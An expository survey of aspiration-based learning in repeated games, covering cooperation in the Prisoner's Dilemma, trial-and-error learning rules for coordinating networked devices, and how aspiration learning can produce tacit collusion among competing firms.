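The number h is the updating speed. A player repeats its action if the payoff reached its aspiration, and otherwise switches with a probability that depends on the shortfall. *Aspiration Adaptation in the Ultimatum Minigame* (Napel, 2002) applies the same rule to bargaining and spells out two further assumptions. However large the shortfall, a player's chance of repeating its last action never falls below a fixed minimum, which gives its behavior some inertia. Trembles change a player's aspiration rather than its action.

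Without trembles, the players always end up repeating one pair of actions, with each player's aspiration equal to the payoff they receive. Napel calls this a convention. Any of the four outcomes of the Prisoner's Dilemma can become one, including an outcome in which a player gets 0 and has learned to expect it.

With trembles, most of these conventions don't last. Karandikar and colleagues proved that if aspirations change slowly enough and trembles are rare enough, both players cooperate most of the time in the long run. The theorem also covers games of coordination and common interest, according to Debraj Ray's summary of the paper.

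A tremble can start players on the way out of mutual defection. In an example with h = 0.01, two players have defected for so long that both aspirations are 1. A tremble then raises Row's aspiration to 1.2. A payoff of 1 now falls slightly short of Row's aspiration, so Row will probably try cooperating before long. When it does, Row gets 0, while Column gets 4 and Column's aspiration rises to 1.03.

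When Row goes back to defecting, Column is no longer quite content with 1 either. Both players now try cooperating from time to time, and each failed attempt raises the other's aspiration by about another 0.03. If both cooperate in the same round, each gets 3, which is far above its aspiration. They keep cooperating, and their aspirations slowly climb toward 3.

This explains much of the difference from Bendor and colleagues' models. In those models, a player who exploits a would-be cooperator keeps its aspiration at 1 for the time being, so a failed attempt at cooperation changes nothing. Here, the attempt raises the exploiter's aspiration, which makes it harder to satisfy.

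Players can leave mutual cooperation too, but they rarely reach a new convention of mutual defection. If a tremble raises Row's aspiration from 3 to 3.2, Row will sometimes defect and Column will defect in response. But mutual defection won't satisfy them until both aspirations fall to about 1. With an h of 0.01, it takes 69 rounds of mutual defection just to get from 3 to 2, compared with a single round when h is 0.5. In Napel's baseline simulation, a badly disappointed player repeats its action 70% of the time, so the chance that two such players both keep defecting for 69 rounds is 0.49⁶⁹, or less than one in 10²¹.

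In Napel's own game, the rule can lead players to an efficient outcome without favoring a particular division of the gains. A proposer either splits 4 points equally or asks for 3. If the proposer asks for 3, the responder can accept the remaining 1 or refuse, which leaves both with nothing. Napel proved that with slow updating and rare trembles in aspirations, refusals almost disappear. Whether the players settle on the equal split, the unequal one or a mixture over time depends on how large the trembles can be.

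The pattern held even when aspirations moved 20% of the way toward each payoff and each player trembled one round in 20. The players split the points equally 62% of the time, unequally 37% of the time, and failed to agree in 1.5% of rounds. Stubborn players, who were less likely to switch after a serious disappointment, got a larger share. But when both players were stubborn, they more often failed to agree, and their combined payoff fell.

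### How fast is too fast?

Tanabe and Masuda worked out how slow updating has to be for a single mistake to end mutual defection. Their analysis applies to players who switch after every disappointment and occasionally take the wrong action. The table follows two such players with an h of 0.1 after Row cooperates by mistake, and lists each player's aspiration at the start of the round.

| Round | Actions | Payoffs | Row's aspiration | Column's aspiration | Who is disappointed |
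|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C, D | 0, 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | Row |
| 2 | D, D | 1, 1 | 0.90 | 1.30 | Column |
| 3 | D, C | 4, 0 | 0.91 | 1.27 | Column |
| 4 | D, D | 1, 1 | 1.22 | 1.14 | both |
| 5 | C, C | 3, 3 | 1.20 | 1.13 | neither |

By round 4, each player has exploited the other once, and neither is content with 1 any longer. This works only if Column's aspiration is still above 1 after the low payoffs of rounds 2 and 3. According to Tanabe and Masuda, that requires

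(P − S)/(T − P) < (1 − h)²

With the payoffs used here, h must be below about 0.42. If h is 0.5, Column's aspiration is only 0.875 at the start of round 4. Mutual defection then satisfies Column but not Row, so Row cooperates alone. The players keep taking turns exploiting each other, with a round of mutual defection after each turn, and average 1.5 each.

A similar calculation, not taken from their paper, shows that two cooperators can recover from a mistaken defection if h is below 2/3. If h is above 2/3, a single payoff of 0 lowers the victim's aspiration from 3 to less than 1. The victim is then content with mutual defection, while the player who made the mistake is not, and they fall into the same cycle.

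Posch, Pichler and Sigmund (1999), in *The efficiency of adapting aspiration levels*, asked when satisficing can become optimizing. They considered aspirations that change through learning or through selection, in which more successful aspiration levels displace others. Masuda and Nakamura describe two of their learning rules, Yesterday and Faraway. Under Yesterday, the aspiration is the previous payoff, so h is 1, and mutual cooperation is difficult. Under Faraway, h is tiny, and players learn to cooperate if T is not too large.

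The payoffs after a mistake explain the limit on T. A player who defects by accident gets T and then P before cooperation resumes. If T + P is greater than 2R, they leave the player's aspiration slightly above R. Mutual cooperation then yields less than the player aspires to, so it defects again. The condition for lasting cooperation is therefore 2R > T + P, the same as for players with a fixed aspiration who use win-stay, lose-shift.

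Posch and colleagues studied games with two actions per player. They suggest from their results that, in many kinds of social interaction, rules based only on a player's own payoff are not enough to reach an efficient outcome.

### Aspirations equal to the average of all past payoffs

Cho and Matsui (2005), in *Learning aspiration in repeated games*, set each player's aspiration equal to the average of all its past payoffs. Updating therefore slows automatically, and the thousandth payoff moves the aspiration only a thousandth of the way toward that payoff. As in the previous model, a player repeats a satisfactory action and otherwise switches with some probability. Cho and Matsui worked out the long-run outcomes for all symmetric games with two players and two actions. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the players cooperate in the limit if and only if the gain from defecting on a cooperator, T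 − R, is modest.

A rough calculation, not from their paper, suggests why the gain matters. Suppose Row's average is slightly above 3, Column's is between 1 and 3, and both change slowly enough to treat as fixed. Mutual cooperation then satisfies Column but not Row, so Row keeps returning to defection. Suppose also that a player who falls well short of its aspiration switches 80% of the time. In the long run, Row exploits Column as often as both defect, and five times as often as Column exploits Row.

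Compared with getting 3 in every round, Row gains T − 3 each time it exploits Column, loses 2 each time both defect and loses 3 each time Column exploits it. For every round in which Row exploits Column, it loses an average of 2 from mutual defection and 0.6 from being exploited, so its net gain is T − 5.6. If T is 4, Row averages less than 3, so its aspiration falls and cooperation can last. If T were above 5.6, Row's average would stay above 3 and mutual cooperation would never satisfy it.

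Plain averages also make it hard for players to get used to mutual defection. In the game used here, every outcome except mutual defection has a joint payoff of more than 2. After one such outcome, at least one player's average stays above 1 however long both then defect. That player's shortfall after n rounds is proportional to 1/n. If its chance of switching is roughly proportional to the shortfall, these chances add up to infinity, and the player is bound to try cooperating again. With a constant h, the shortfall instead shrinks by a fixed percentage each round, so the chances have a finite sum and the player may never try again unless a tremble disturbs it.

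Arieli and Babichenko (2011), in *Average Testing and the Efficient Boundary*, asked whether a rule of this type could reach a Pareto-efficient result in games of any size. Their players aspire to slightly more than their own average so far, and a disappointed player picks an action at random. The rule can fail even in a small game like this one:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 2, 0 | 0, 2 |
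| **Bottom** | 1, 3 | 3, 1 |

If both players have averaged 1.5, each outcome satisfies one of them and disappoints the other. They cycle through the four outcomes forever and keep averaging 1.5, although they would each average 2 if they alternated between the two bottom outcomes.

In another of their examples, one outcome would satisfy both players, but they never reach it because a player who is satisfied with the current outcome would have to change actions.

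In Arieli and Babichenko's solution, each player chooses a plan for a whole block of rounds and judges it by its average payoff. A plan can alternate between actions, so the players can find combinations that no single pair of actions offers. Arieli and Babichenko proved that with long enough blocks, both players' averages come close to a Pareto-efficient and individually rational result in almost every two-player game. But the number of plans grows quickly with the length of the block. With two actions and blocks of ten rounds, each player has 1,024 plans, so finding a good combination at random may take a very long time.

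### When both players want the same outcome

In a game of common interest, such as the choice between the two cafés, one outcome is best for both players. The two meanings of "optimal" agree at that outcome, because each player's action is a best reply to the other's and the joint payoff is as high as possible. The players may still settle for an inferior equilibrium.

High initial aspirations reduce this risk, because a player who expects 3 won't be content with 1. Pazgal (1998), in *Satisficing Leads to Cooperation in Mutual Interests Games*, showed that the players are almost certain to converge to the outcome that is best for both if their initial aspirations are high enough and certain assumptions about trembles hold. In simulations, this result did not depend much on how the players trembled.

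Pazgal's players base their aspirations on the highest payoffs they have experienced. According to Masuda and Nakamura, Kim (1999) studied similar games in *Satisficing and optimality in 2 × 2 common interest games*, but with aspirations that follow the average payoff over time.

Fast updating is sometimes an advantage in these games. Jaideep Roy's *When Aspiring and Rational Agents Strive to Coordinate* pairs a player who follows an aspiration with one who always chooses the best reply for the current round. If the optimizer sometimes makes small mistakes, the pair reaches the better equilibrium most of the time, provided the other player's aspiration changes fast enough.

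### Strong reactions and opponents who don't learn

Masuda and Nakamura returned to Macy and Flache's Bush–Mosteller learners and asked whether they could cooperate with adaptive aspirations if they reacted more strongly. In their version, the stimulus is

s = tanh[β × (payoff − A)]

which is always between −1 and 1. The parameter β determines how strongly the player reacts. If a payoff exceeds the aspiration by 1, the stimulus is 0.46 with a β of 0.5 and 0.995 with a β of 3. In the second case, the player is almost certain to repeat its action in the next round.

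The simulations used payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Two learners cooperated in a large share of rounds if β was above about 2.7 and h was small. They often reached this level within 100 rounds, and still cooperated fairly often when 10% of their actions were mistakes. Macy and Flache's learners cooperated much less. A player who reacts strongly can become nearly certain to cooperate before getting used to the payoff of 3, whereas a player who reacts weakly gets used to it too soon.

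Updating could also be too slow for the length of the game. When h was below about 0.03, aspirations had not settled after 1,000 rounds, and cooperation depended on their starting values. Speeds of up to about 0.25 made little difference to the required ratio of cooperation's benefit to its cost.

Masuda and Nakamura also matched a learner with a β of 3 and an h of 0.3 against opponents with fixed strategies. The last column shows roughly what the best possible play would earn without mistakes.

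| Opponent | Learner's behavior | Learner's average payoff | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | mostly defects | more than 4.5 | 5 |
| Always defects | mostly defects | about 1 | 1 |
| Tit-for-tat | cooperates about half the time | about 2.5 | 3 |
| Generous tit-for-tat | mostly cooperates | about 3 | 3 |

The adaptive aspiration corrects the main weakness of win-stay, lose-shift, which is that constant defectors can exploit it. Against a constant defector, the learner's aspiration falls to about 1, so it settles on mutual defection. Against someone who always cooperates, the aspiration rises well above 3, and the learner keeps defecting because the payoff from mutual cooperation would be below its aspiration.

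These learners also did well in evolving populations. In one simulation, 25 of them started among 2,560 players with fixed strategies, ten for each of 256 ways of reacting to the previous round. Players copied those with higher payoffs, and the learners eventually took over. Masuda and Nakamura left out mutation, so no new strategy could appear and challenge the learners.

### Which optimum the players approach

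In the favorable results for the Prisoner's Dilemma, the players reach the highest joint payoff instead of playing their best replies, even though they are able to find a better action. Bendor and colleagues point out that a single learner in their model always ends up with the highest possible payoff when the environment has no randomness. Masuda and Nakamura's learner likewise finds the best reply to an opponent who always cooperates or always defects, but it cooperates with a copy of itself because the copy reacts to being exploited.

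More generally, adaptive aspirations favor Pareto-efficient outcomes, which don't always have the highest joint payoff. Suppose the two friends' payoffs are 5 and 2 at one café, 2 and 3 at the other, and 0 each if they go to different cafés. The joint payoff is 7 at the first café and 5 at the second. But both outcomes are efficient and give each friend more than the 0 they could guarantee themselves, so both are steady states in Bendor and colleagues' 2001 model. If the friends' aspirations start close to 2 and 3, they may settle permanently at the second café, despite its lower joint payoff.

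Even efficiency depends on how the players learn. Aspirations have to change slowly, but choices have to respond to the latest payoff. Bendor and colleagues note that players who weighted their whole history equally when choosing actions would hardly react to a single defection, so the defector could keep its gain for longer. Most of these models also require some source of disturbance, because players who have learned to expect a payoff of 1 would otherwise have no reason to leave mutual defection.

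Bendor and colleagues expect cooperation to weaken in larger groups because one player's defection has less effect on each of the others, and because more players must switch at the same time to restore cooperation. If two disappointed defectors each have a 50% chance of switching, the chance that both cooperate in the next round is one in four. With ten players, the chance that all cooperate is one in 1,024. Bendor and colleagues conclude that with infinitely many players, each too small to affect the others, play can settle only at a Nash equilibrium.

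## Aspiration rules designed for many players and noisy payoffs

Bendor and colleagues expected cooperation to weaken in larger groups, but engineers often have to coordinate many machines. Devices in a wireless network, for example, may have to select their own links or time their use of a shared channel. No device has information about what the others are doing, and there may be no usable formula for how their actions affect its performance. But each device can measure its own results, which is all the information an aspiration rule needs.

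Economists and biologists use aspiration rules to explain behavior, but an engineer can choose the rule that every machine follows, and can therefore ask which rule leads to which outcome.

### Rare experiments and a stored benchmark

*Learning by Trial and Error* (Young, 2008) describes a simple rule that Young developed with Jason Marden, Gürdal Arslan and Jeff Shamma. Each player stores a benchmark action and a benchmark payoff, which serves as its aspiration level. The player normally repeats the benchmark action, but with a small probability ε it tries another one. If the new action yields a higher payoff than the benchmark, the player adopts that action and payoff as its new benchmarks. Otherwise it returns to the old action.

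Players who follow this rule spend nearly all their time at a pure Nash equilibrium, in which nobody randomizes, if the game is weakly acyclic. A game is weakly acyclic if, from any outcome, some series of improvements by one player at a time ends at a pure Nash equilibrium. The Prisoner's Dilemma is weakly acyclic because each cooperator gains by switching to defection. In other games, improvements can cycle even though a pure equilibrium exists elsewhere.

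### Trial-and-error learning

Young wanted a rule that also works in games with such cycles. In those games, a player's benchmark can become outdated because somebody else has changed their action. Young's solution is to give each player one of four moods:

- A **content** player repeats its benchmark action and experiments with probability ε, keeping only experiments that raise its payoff. If its payoff changes when it has not experimented, it becomes hopeful after a rise and watchful after a fall.
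- A **hopeful** player repeats its action. If the payoff is still above the benchmark, the player becomes content and raises its benchmark to the new payoff. If the payoff is back at the benchmark, the player becomes content with the old benchmark, and if it is lower, watchful.
- A **watchful** player also repeats its action. It becomes discontent if the payoff is still below the benchmark, content if it is back at the benchmark, and hopeful if it is higher.
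- A **discontent** player picks an action at random in every round. Each time, it has some chance of becoming content and taking its current action and payoff as its new benchmarks, even if the payoff is lower than before.

The table shows how two players could move from mutual cooperation to mutual defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0. Both start out content, with a benchmark of 3, and Row experiments in the first round.

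| Round | Actions | Payoffs | Row's mood afterward | Column's mood afterward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | D, C | 4, 0 | content | watchful |
| 2 | D, C | 4, 0 | content | discontent |
| 3 | D, D | 1, 1 | watchful | content |
| 4 | D, D | 1, 1 | discontent | content |
| 5 | D, D | 1, 1 | content | content |

Column happens to choose defection in round 3 and becomes content with a payoff of 1. Row does the same in round 5. If one player now tries cooperating, it gets 0 and goes back to defecting. The other player gets 4 and becomes hopeful, but its payoff returns to 1 in the next round, so it keeps its old benchmark. Changing the benchmarks takes at least two experiments, made together or in close succession.

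If players follow this rule, the share of time they spend at a pure Nash equilibrium approaches 100% as experiments become rarer. Young's theorem gives a lower bound of 1 − ε on this share when ε is small enough, but the bound can't hold exactly as written, because with two players somebody is experimenting in nearly 2ε of all rounds. The theorem doesn't determine which equilibrium the players reach if there are several.

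The game must have at least one pure Nash equilibrium. With three or more players, it must also be interdependent, meaning that any group that excludes at least one player can change the payoff of someone outside the group. Young gives an example of a game that isn't interdependent. The third of three players always gets the same payoff, so if it starts out content, it never changes its action. If the only pure equilibrium requires it to play a different action, the other two may cycle forever.

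Discontent lets players escape from cycles. One player's improvement hurts another, who starts choosing at random and makes the rest discontent too. Once everybody is discontent, they may all pick their part of an equilibrium in the same round and become content.

Reaching an equilibrium can take a long time. If ten discontent players have three actions each, the chance that they pick a particular equilibrium in a given round is one in 59,049. If each then becomes content with probability one half, the chance that all of them settle there is about one in 60 million. Young's proof uses this route, but players may find faster ones.

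### Stochastic stability with two states

Young's proof looks for stochastically stable states, those whose long-run share of the time doesn't shrink to zero as experiments become ever rarer.

A simplified version of the Prisoner's Dilemma above illustrates this. Suppose the players are always in one of two states, mutual cooperation or mutual defection. One experiment by either player is enough to end cooperation, which happens with a probability of about 2ε per round. Ending mutual defection takes an experiment by both in the same round, which has a probability of ε². In the long run, the players must move in each direction equally often, so

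share of cooperation × 2ε = share of defection × ε²

The share of defection is therefore 2/(2 + ε).

| ε | Average wait to leave cooperation | Average wait to leave defection | Long-run share of defection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5 rounds | 100 rounds | 95.2% |
| 0.01 | 50 rounds | 10,000 rounds | 99.5% |
| 0.001 | 500 rounds | 1,000,000 rounds | 99.95% |

Only mutual defection is stochastically stable here. If one experiment were enough to move the players in either direction, with probability 2ε from cooperation to defection and ε from defection to cooperation, they would spend a third of their time cooperating however small ε was, and both states would be stochastically stable.

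The table also shows that making experiments rarer, with a smaller ε, brings the long-run share closer to 100% but means players take longer to get there. If it takes two experiments to leave the worse of two equilibria, players who start there with ε = 0.001 may stay for around a million rounds.

### Favoring the highest total payoff

Trial-and-error learning leads to mutual best replies, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma means mutual defection. Marden, Young and Pao (2011), in *Achieving Pareto Optimality Through Distributed Learning*, changed the rule so that players spend most of their time at the outcome with the highest joint payoff. The players still don't communicate, and the game doesn't need a pure equilibrium.

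In this version, players have only two moods, content and discontent, and their payoffs lie between 0 and 1. A content player stays content as long as its action and payoff match its benchmarks. After any change, including one from its own experiment, it accepts the new action and payoff as benchmarks with probability

ε^(1 − payoff)

and otherwise becomes discontent. A discontent player chooses at random and uses the same formula to decide whether to settle. In Young's rule, by contrast, the chance of settling doesn't shrink as ε does, and a content player whose experiment fails simply returns to its old action.

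The probability that two players both settle is the product of their separate probabilities, ε^(2 − joint payoff), so it depends only on the sum of their payoffs. Dividing the payoffs of the Prisoner's Dilemma by 5 gives the following probabilities when ε is 0.01.

| Outcome | Payoffs | Joint payoff | Chance that both settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 0.6, 0.6 | 1.2 | 2.5% |
| One exploits the other | 0.8, 0 | 0.8 | 0.4% |
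| Both defect | 0.2, 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.06% |

Two discontent players are about 40 times as likely to settle on mutual cooperation as on mutual defection, and about 250 times as likely if ε is 0.001. A single experiment can usually disturb any of these outcomes, so none is protected the way an equilibrium is under Young's rule. How easily players settle on an outcome therefore determines how much time they spend there.

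A cooperator that tries defecting may well accept its payoff of 0.8, but the other player accepts a payoff of 0 only 1% of the time. The other player usually becomes discontent, and its random choices soon change the defector's payoff too.

The result depends on how the engineer scales the payoffs. Doubling one machine's payoffs gives that machine more weight in the total and can change which outcome is best.

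This rule also requires experiments to be extremely rare. A content player experiments with probability ε^c, where c is at least the number of players. With ten players and an ε of 0.01, that is at most 10⁻²⁰ per round. A machine making a million choices a second would go about three million years between experiments. A practical system would have to experiment far more often, outside the range the theorem covers.

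### Coordinating a network and sharing a channel

Engineers can also use a rule without moods if the players' interests are similar enough. *Aspiration Learning in Coordination Games* (Chasparis, Arapostathis and Shamma, 2011) extends the model of Karandikar and colleagues to any number of players and actions. In that model, aspirations follow payoffs, with occasional random perturbations. The paper also corrects a mathematical error in the original analysis.

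Their theorem applies to games with a set of good outcomes that everybody prefers to all others. From any other outcome that isn't a Nash equilibrium, some player must be able to gain without hurting anyone. It must also be possible to break up a bad equilibrium through a series of deviations that leave everyone involved worse off than before, so that disappointment spreads. If trembles are small and rare, aspirations change slowly, and payoffs meet one further condition, the players spend nearly all their time at good outcomes.

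The requirement about bad equilibria rules out some versions of the Stag Hunt. In the version that Chasparis and colleagues use, two hare hunters get 3 each. If one of them hunts the stag alone, that hunter gets 0 and the other gets 2, so both are disappointed. In the version used earlier for Bush–Mosteller learning, the remaining hare hunter's payoff rises from 1 to 3, so only one player is disappointed and the theorem doesn't apply.

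Chasparis and colleagues simulated six nodes in a ring, each able to receive information through links from its two neighbors. A node earned 1 for every other node whose information reached it, directly or indirectly, and lost 1/8 for each of its own links. The best network is a wheel, in which information travels around the ring in one direction, so every node needs only one link and earns 4.875. A line of nodes with links in both directions is also a Nash equilibrium, but the four middle nodes need two links each and earn only 4.75. In the run they present, the nodes formed a wheel and kept it nearly all the time. The theorem does not cover this game because it has too many ties between payoffs.

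Chasparis and colleagues also studied users who share a communication channel. Each user chooses a power level, and the one with the highest level gets through. If several users tie for the highest, all transmissions fail. They proved that, under similar conditions, failures almost disappear and each of n users succeeds 1/n of the time. In a simulation with two users and four power levels, each user's share of successes approached one half.

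Even with equal long-run shares, one user may keep the channel for a long time before another takes over if trembles are rare. The users may also waste power. In the simulation, they could earn a total of 1.7 by using the two lowest power levels but only 1.3 by using the two highest. Both outcomes count as successes, and the theorem doesn't establish which is more common.

### Why noise is a problem

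Measurement errors can easily mislead a player that compares single payoffs with a benchmark. Suppose a player using Young's four moods has a benchmark of 3, its true payoff is also 3, and errors are equally likely to be positive or negative. The measured payoff is below 3 about half the time. Two low measurements in a row make the player discontent, and this will usually happen within a few rounds even if nobody has changed their action.

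Young describes a version in which players ignore payoff changes smaller than a set tolerance. It leads to approximate equilibria, where nobody can gain more than the tolerance by switching. A large enough tolerance would prevent false alarms, but players would also miss real improvements smaller than the tolerance.

Players could instead average many measurements. But the averages are useful only if the other players keep their actions fixed in the meantime, so everyone has to follow the same schedule of exploration phases. Chasparis (2017) points out in *Stochastic Stability of Perturbed Learning Automata in Positive-Utility Games* that long phases may make it harder to respond when the environment changes.

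Chasparis instead lets each payoff change the player's choice probabilities only a little, so that errors tend to cancel out over many rounds. In the 2017 rule, payoffs are always positive, and the probability q of the action just taken rises by θ × payoff × (1 − q), where θ is a small step size. This is Bush–Mosteller learning with an aspiration of 0 and occasional trembles. The rule filters noise but can favor an inferior equilibrium in the Stag Hunt.

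### Adding an aspiration to the noise filter

Chasparis (2025), in *Aspiration-based Perturbed Learning Automata in Weakly-Acyclic Games with Noisy Utility Measurements*, added an aspiration level to this rule. The probability q now rises by θ × w × (1 − q), where the weight w is

- the payoff, if it is at least A
- the payoff minus ζ × (A − payoff), but never less than a small positive minimum, if the payoff is below A.

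The number ζ determines how strongly the player reacts to a shortfall. A disappointing payoff still makes the action more likely, but usually by much less than a satisfactory one does. The aspiration moves toward the measured payoffs more slowly than the choice probabilities change.

The simulations used a θ of 0.06, a ζ of 30 and a minimum weight of 0.04. With an aspiration of 4, these settings give the following results.

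| Payoff | Weight | Share of the gap between q and 1 that closes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 30% |
| 4 | 4 | 24% |
| 3.9 | 0.9 | 5.4% |
| 3 | 0.04 | 0.24% |

Chasparis proved that in weakly acyclic games with positive payoffs, only pure Nash equilibria can be stochastically stable under this rule. The theorem assumes that if one player deviates from an equilibrium and the result is not an equilibrium, that player's payoff falls. It also requires very rare trembles, small steps and a very small minimum weight.

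The theorem allows for noise, but only if the errors stay within a small fixed limit and never make a measured payoff zero or negative. It therefore doesn't cover normally distributed errors, which can exceed any fixed limit.

Adding 1 to every payoff in the Prisoner's Dilemma makes them all positive, so the theorem predicts mutual defection. Karandikar and colleagues' players mostly cooperate in the same game, because a large disappointment often makes them switch at once. When a payoff disappoints Chasparis's players, they only become slightly less likely to switch back to their other actions.

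If a game has several equilibria, the rule favors those that players can reach most easily through a series of improvements. The difficulty of each improvement is proportional to 1 divided by the payoff it leads to, so high payoffs make an equilibrium easier to reach, but the rule doesn't always favor the best equilibrium.

Hunting the stag together does win in the Stag Hunt. In Chasparis's simulations, two stag hunters got 5 each and two hare hunters got 4 each. If they chose differently, the stag hunter got 1 and the hare hunter got 3. Hunting hares is safer, because against a partner who picks at random it earns 3.5 on average, compared with 3 for hunting the stag. But once the two have chosen differently, the step to hunting the stag together has a lower resistance (1/5) than the step to hunting hares together (1/4).

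Chasparis ran ten simulations at each of several lengths, with and without noise. Under the 2017 rule, the players rarely hunted the stag together. With the aspiration added, the share of rounds in which they hunted it together approached 100% as the simulations got longer.

These results agree with the theorem, but the players probably reached them through a different process from the one in the theorem, where one player trembles alone. Chasparis approximates the probability that a single tremble leads a player to adopt a worse action permanently as about exp(−1.6/(θ × minimum weight)). With the settings above, this is roughly 10⁻²⁹⁸, so such a switch would never happen in a simulation.

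A calculation from the update rule, not taken from the paper, suggests that simultaneous trembles matter more. Each player trembled in 4% of rounds and then chose either action with equal probability, so both switched by accident about once in 2,500 rounds. If two hare hunters with aspirations of 4 do this, each gets 5, and each one's probability of hunting the stag rises from almost zero to about 30%. If two stag hunters with aspirations of 5 do it, each gets only 4, and each one's probability of hunting hares rises by 0.24 percentage points. Players can therefore leave the worse equilibrium much more easily than the better one.

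Smaller steps make behavior less erratic but lengthen the wait, which Chasparis acknowledges could be too long for engineering uses. One suggestion is to start with large steps, so that the machines explore quickly, then reduce them.

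## Aspirations and tacit collusion among competing firms

Competing firms that reach the highest joint payoff do so at their customers' expense. Tacit collusion means that firms keep prices or outputs near the level that maximizes their joint profit without agreeing to do so. As *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) points out, the current legal theory of collusion focuses on explicit agreements, so firms can legally reach the same result without one.

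Many models of collusion use a Cournot duopoly, in which two firms each decide how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. Suppose the price is 1 minus total output and production costs nothing.

| Outcome | Each firm's output | Price | Each firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest joint profit | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.125 |
| Cournot equilibrium | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.111 |
| Perfect competition | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |

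In the Cournot equilibrium, each firm's output is the best reply to the other's, but as in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the outputs that give the highest joint profit are not best replies to each other. If one firm produces 0.25, the other's best reply is 0.375, which earns it 0.141 and leaves its rival with 0.094.

### Normal profit as an aspiration

Economists have long argued that a firm must earn at least "normal" profits to survive. If it earns less, it may go bankrupt, another company may take it over, or its shareholders may replace its managers. Dixon (2000), in *Keeping up with the Joneses*, takes normal profit to be the average profit in the economy. A firm under this pressure resembles an aspiration learner, with normal profit as its aspiration. Unlike Karandikar and colleagues' players, it can't get used to low profits, because the profits of firms in other markets determine its aspiration.

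Dixon's economy has infinitely many identical markets, each with two firms that always face each other. A firm keeps its strategy if its profit reaches the aspiration and otherwise experiments. Dixon makes three assumptions:

1. Two firms can reach the highest joint profit while earning the same amount each.
2. In the long run, the aspiration is at least the economy's average profit. It never exceeds what each firm earns at the highest joint profit.
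3. An experimenting firm has at least some minimum chance, however small, of picking any given strategy.

He proved that if a positive share of markets ever colludes, the share of colluding markets approaches 100%.

The proof starts from the fact that a colluding market never changes, because both firms earn the most that any pair can average and so neither falls below the aspiration. The share of colluding markets can therefore only grow.

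Because experimenting firms may pick any strategy, some fixed fraction of the markets with at least one disappointed firm moves to collusion within a couple of periods. If such markets remained common, these moves would eventually add up to more than 100% of all markets, which is impossible. So the share of markets with a disappointed firm must shrink to zero.

In the long run, practically every firm earns at least the average profit, which can happen only if they all earn the same. Since firms in some markets collude, that common profit must be the collusive profit.

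The Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0 shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose that 1% of markets start with mutual cooperation and the rest with mutual defection, that the aspiration equals the average profit, and that disappointed firms experiment by picking an action at random. The average is 1.02, so a payoff of 1 is just below the aspiration and all the defectors experiment. A quarter of their markets move to mutual cooperation and stay there. In another half, one firm exploits the other, and the exploited firm experiments again. After four periods, 46% of markets cooperate, and after 20 periods about 92% do.

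### Collusion with 21 possible outputs

Dixon also simulated the Cournot duopoly from the table. Firms could choose among 21 outputs between 0.1 and 0.6. All 231 different pairs of outputs were equally common at the start. Disappointed firms picked one of the 21 outputs at random. Average profit eventually reached 0.125, the collusive level.

Convergence was slow because two experimenting firms have only a 1 in 441 chance of both picking 0.25. It was also uneven, because whenever average profit rose above what some pair of outputs earned, all the firms producing that pair started experimenting at once. They tried outputs across the whole range, many of which earned very little, so average profit dropped sharply before climbing again.

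The Cournot equilibrium was more common than collusion for a while early on. Firms in that equilibrium were satisfied while the average was below 0.111, and it was easier to reach by experiment than collusion was. After about 50 periods, collusion had become more common.

A colluding firm could raise its profit from 0.125 to 0.141 by producing more, but it never finds out because it is satisfied. If it did try, its rival's profit would fall below the aspiration, and the rival would start experimenting too.

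### When collusion doesn't take over

The theorem requires some markets to be colluding at the start. If every market in the Prisoner's Dilemma starts with mutual defection, every firm earns exactly the average profit of 1, so nothing changes.

The theorem also requires firms to experiment somewhat randomly. If disappointed firms always switch to the best reply in the Prisoner's Dilemma, exploited cooperators start defecting and disappointed defectors keep defecting. Markets that already cooperate continue to do so, but no other markets start cooperating. Dixon considers this exception fragile, because even a tiny chance of choosing cooperation by mistake restores the theorem.

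A very high temptation payoff violates the first assumption. In one of Dixon's examples, the payoffs are 6, 2, 1 and 0. Two firms that took turns exploiting each other would average 3, more than the 2 they would get by cooperating. When firms experiment at random, they never stop switching strategies, and the economy settles at 12.5% of markets with both firms cooperating, 50% with one firm exploiting the other, and 37.5% with both defecting (Dixon's text swaps the last two figures). The average profit is 2.125, so even cooperating firms earn less than the average and keep experimenting.

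Collusion also fails if aspirations are too high, for example if firms aspire to the highest profit any firm has ever earned. In the Prisoner's Dilemma that is the temptation payoff, which two firms can't both get at once.

Unequal costs cause a similar problem. Suppose cooperation earns one firm 2 and its less efficient rival 1.5. Even if firms in every market cooperated, average profit would be 1.75, so the less efficient firms would keep experimenting. Dixon addresses this by letting them aspire to 0.5 less than the average. Cooperation then takes over if average profit starts above 1, but mutual defection can last if it starts lower. Dixon expects the main result to be similarly robust to having more than two firms in a market, differences between markets and the entry of new firms, but hasn't proved this.

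### Comparing with a rival, and changing rivals

The outcome depends heavily on whose profits a firm looks at. In 1997 Fernando Vega-Redondo studied a single market in which firms copy the output of whichever firm earned the most. All firms sell at the same price, so as long as the price is above cost, the firm that produces the most earns the most. The others copy it, the price falls, and the market ends up at perfect competition, the worst outcome for the firms. A firm that compares itself only with its rival doesn't notice that both are doing badly, whereas Dixon's firms notice because they compare themselves with firms in other markets.

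Fixed pairing is just as important. *Convergence of aspirations and (partial) cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma* (Vega-Redondo and Palomino, 1999) studies a large population whose members get new partners every period. They share an aspiration that follows a population statistic such as the average payoff, and the more dissatisfied they are, the more readily they switch actions. Vega-Redondo and Palomino found that if members respond strongly enough to dissatisfaction, a constant share of them cooperates in the long run, but always less than half.

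A calculation, not taken from their paper, suggests why. With payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0 again, and a share p of the population cooperating, the average payoff is 1 + 2p. Anyone who meets a cooperator gets 3 or 4 and is satisfied. Against a defector, a cooperator gets 0, which is 1 + 2p below the average, while a defector gets 1, which is only 2p below it. Cooperators who meet a defector are therefore more likely to switch than defectors who do, so switches in the two directions can balance only if cooperators are in the minority. If the chance of switching is proportional to the shortfall, they balance when a quarter of the population cooperates, which gives an average payoff of 1.5.

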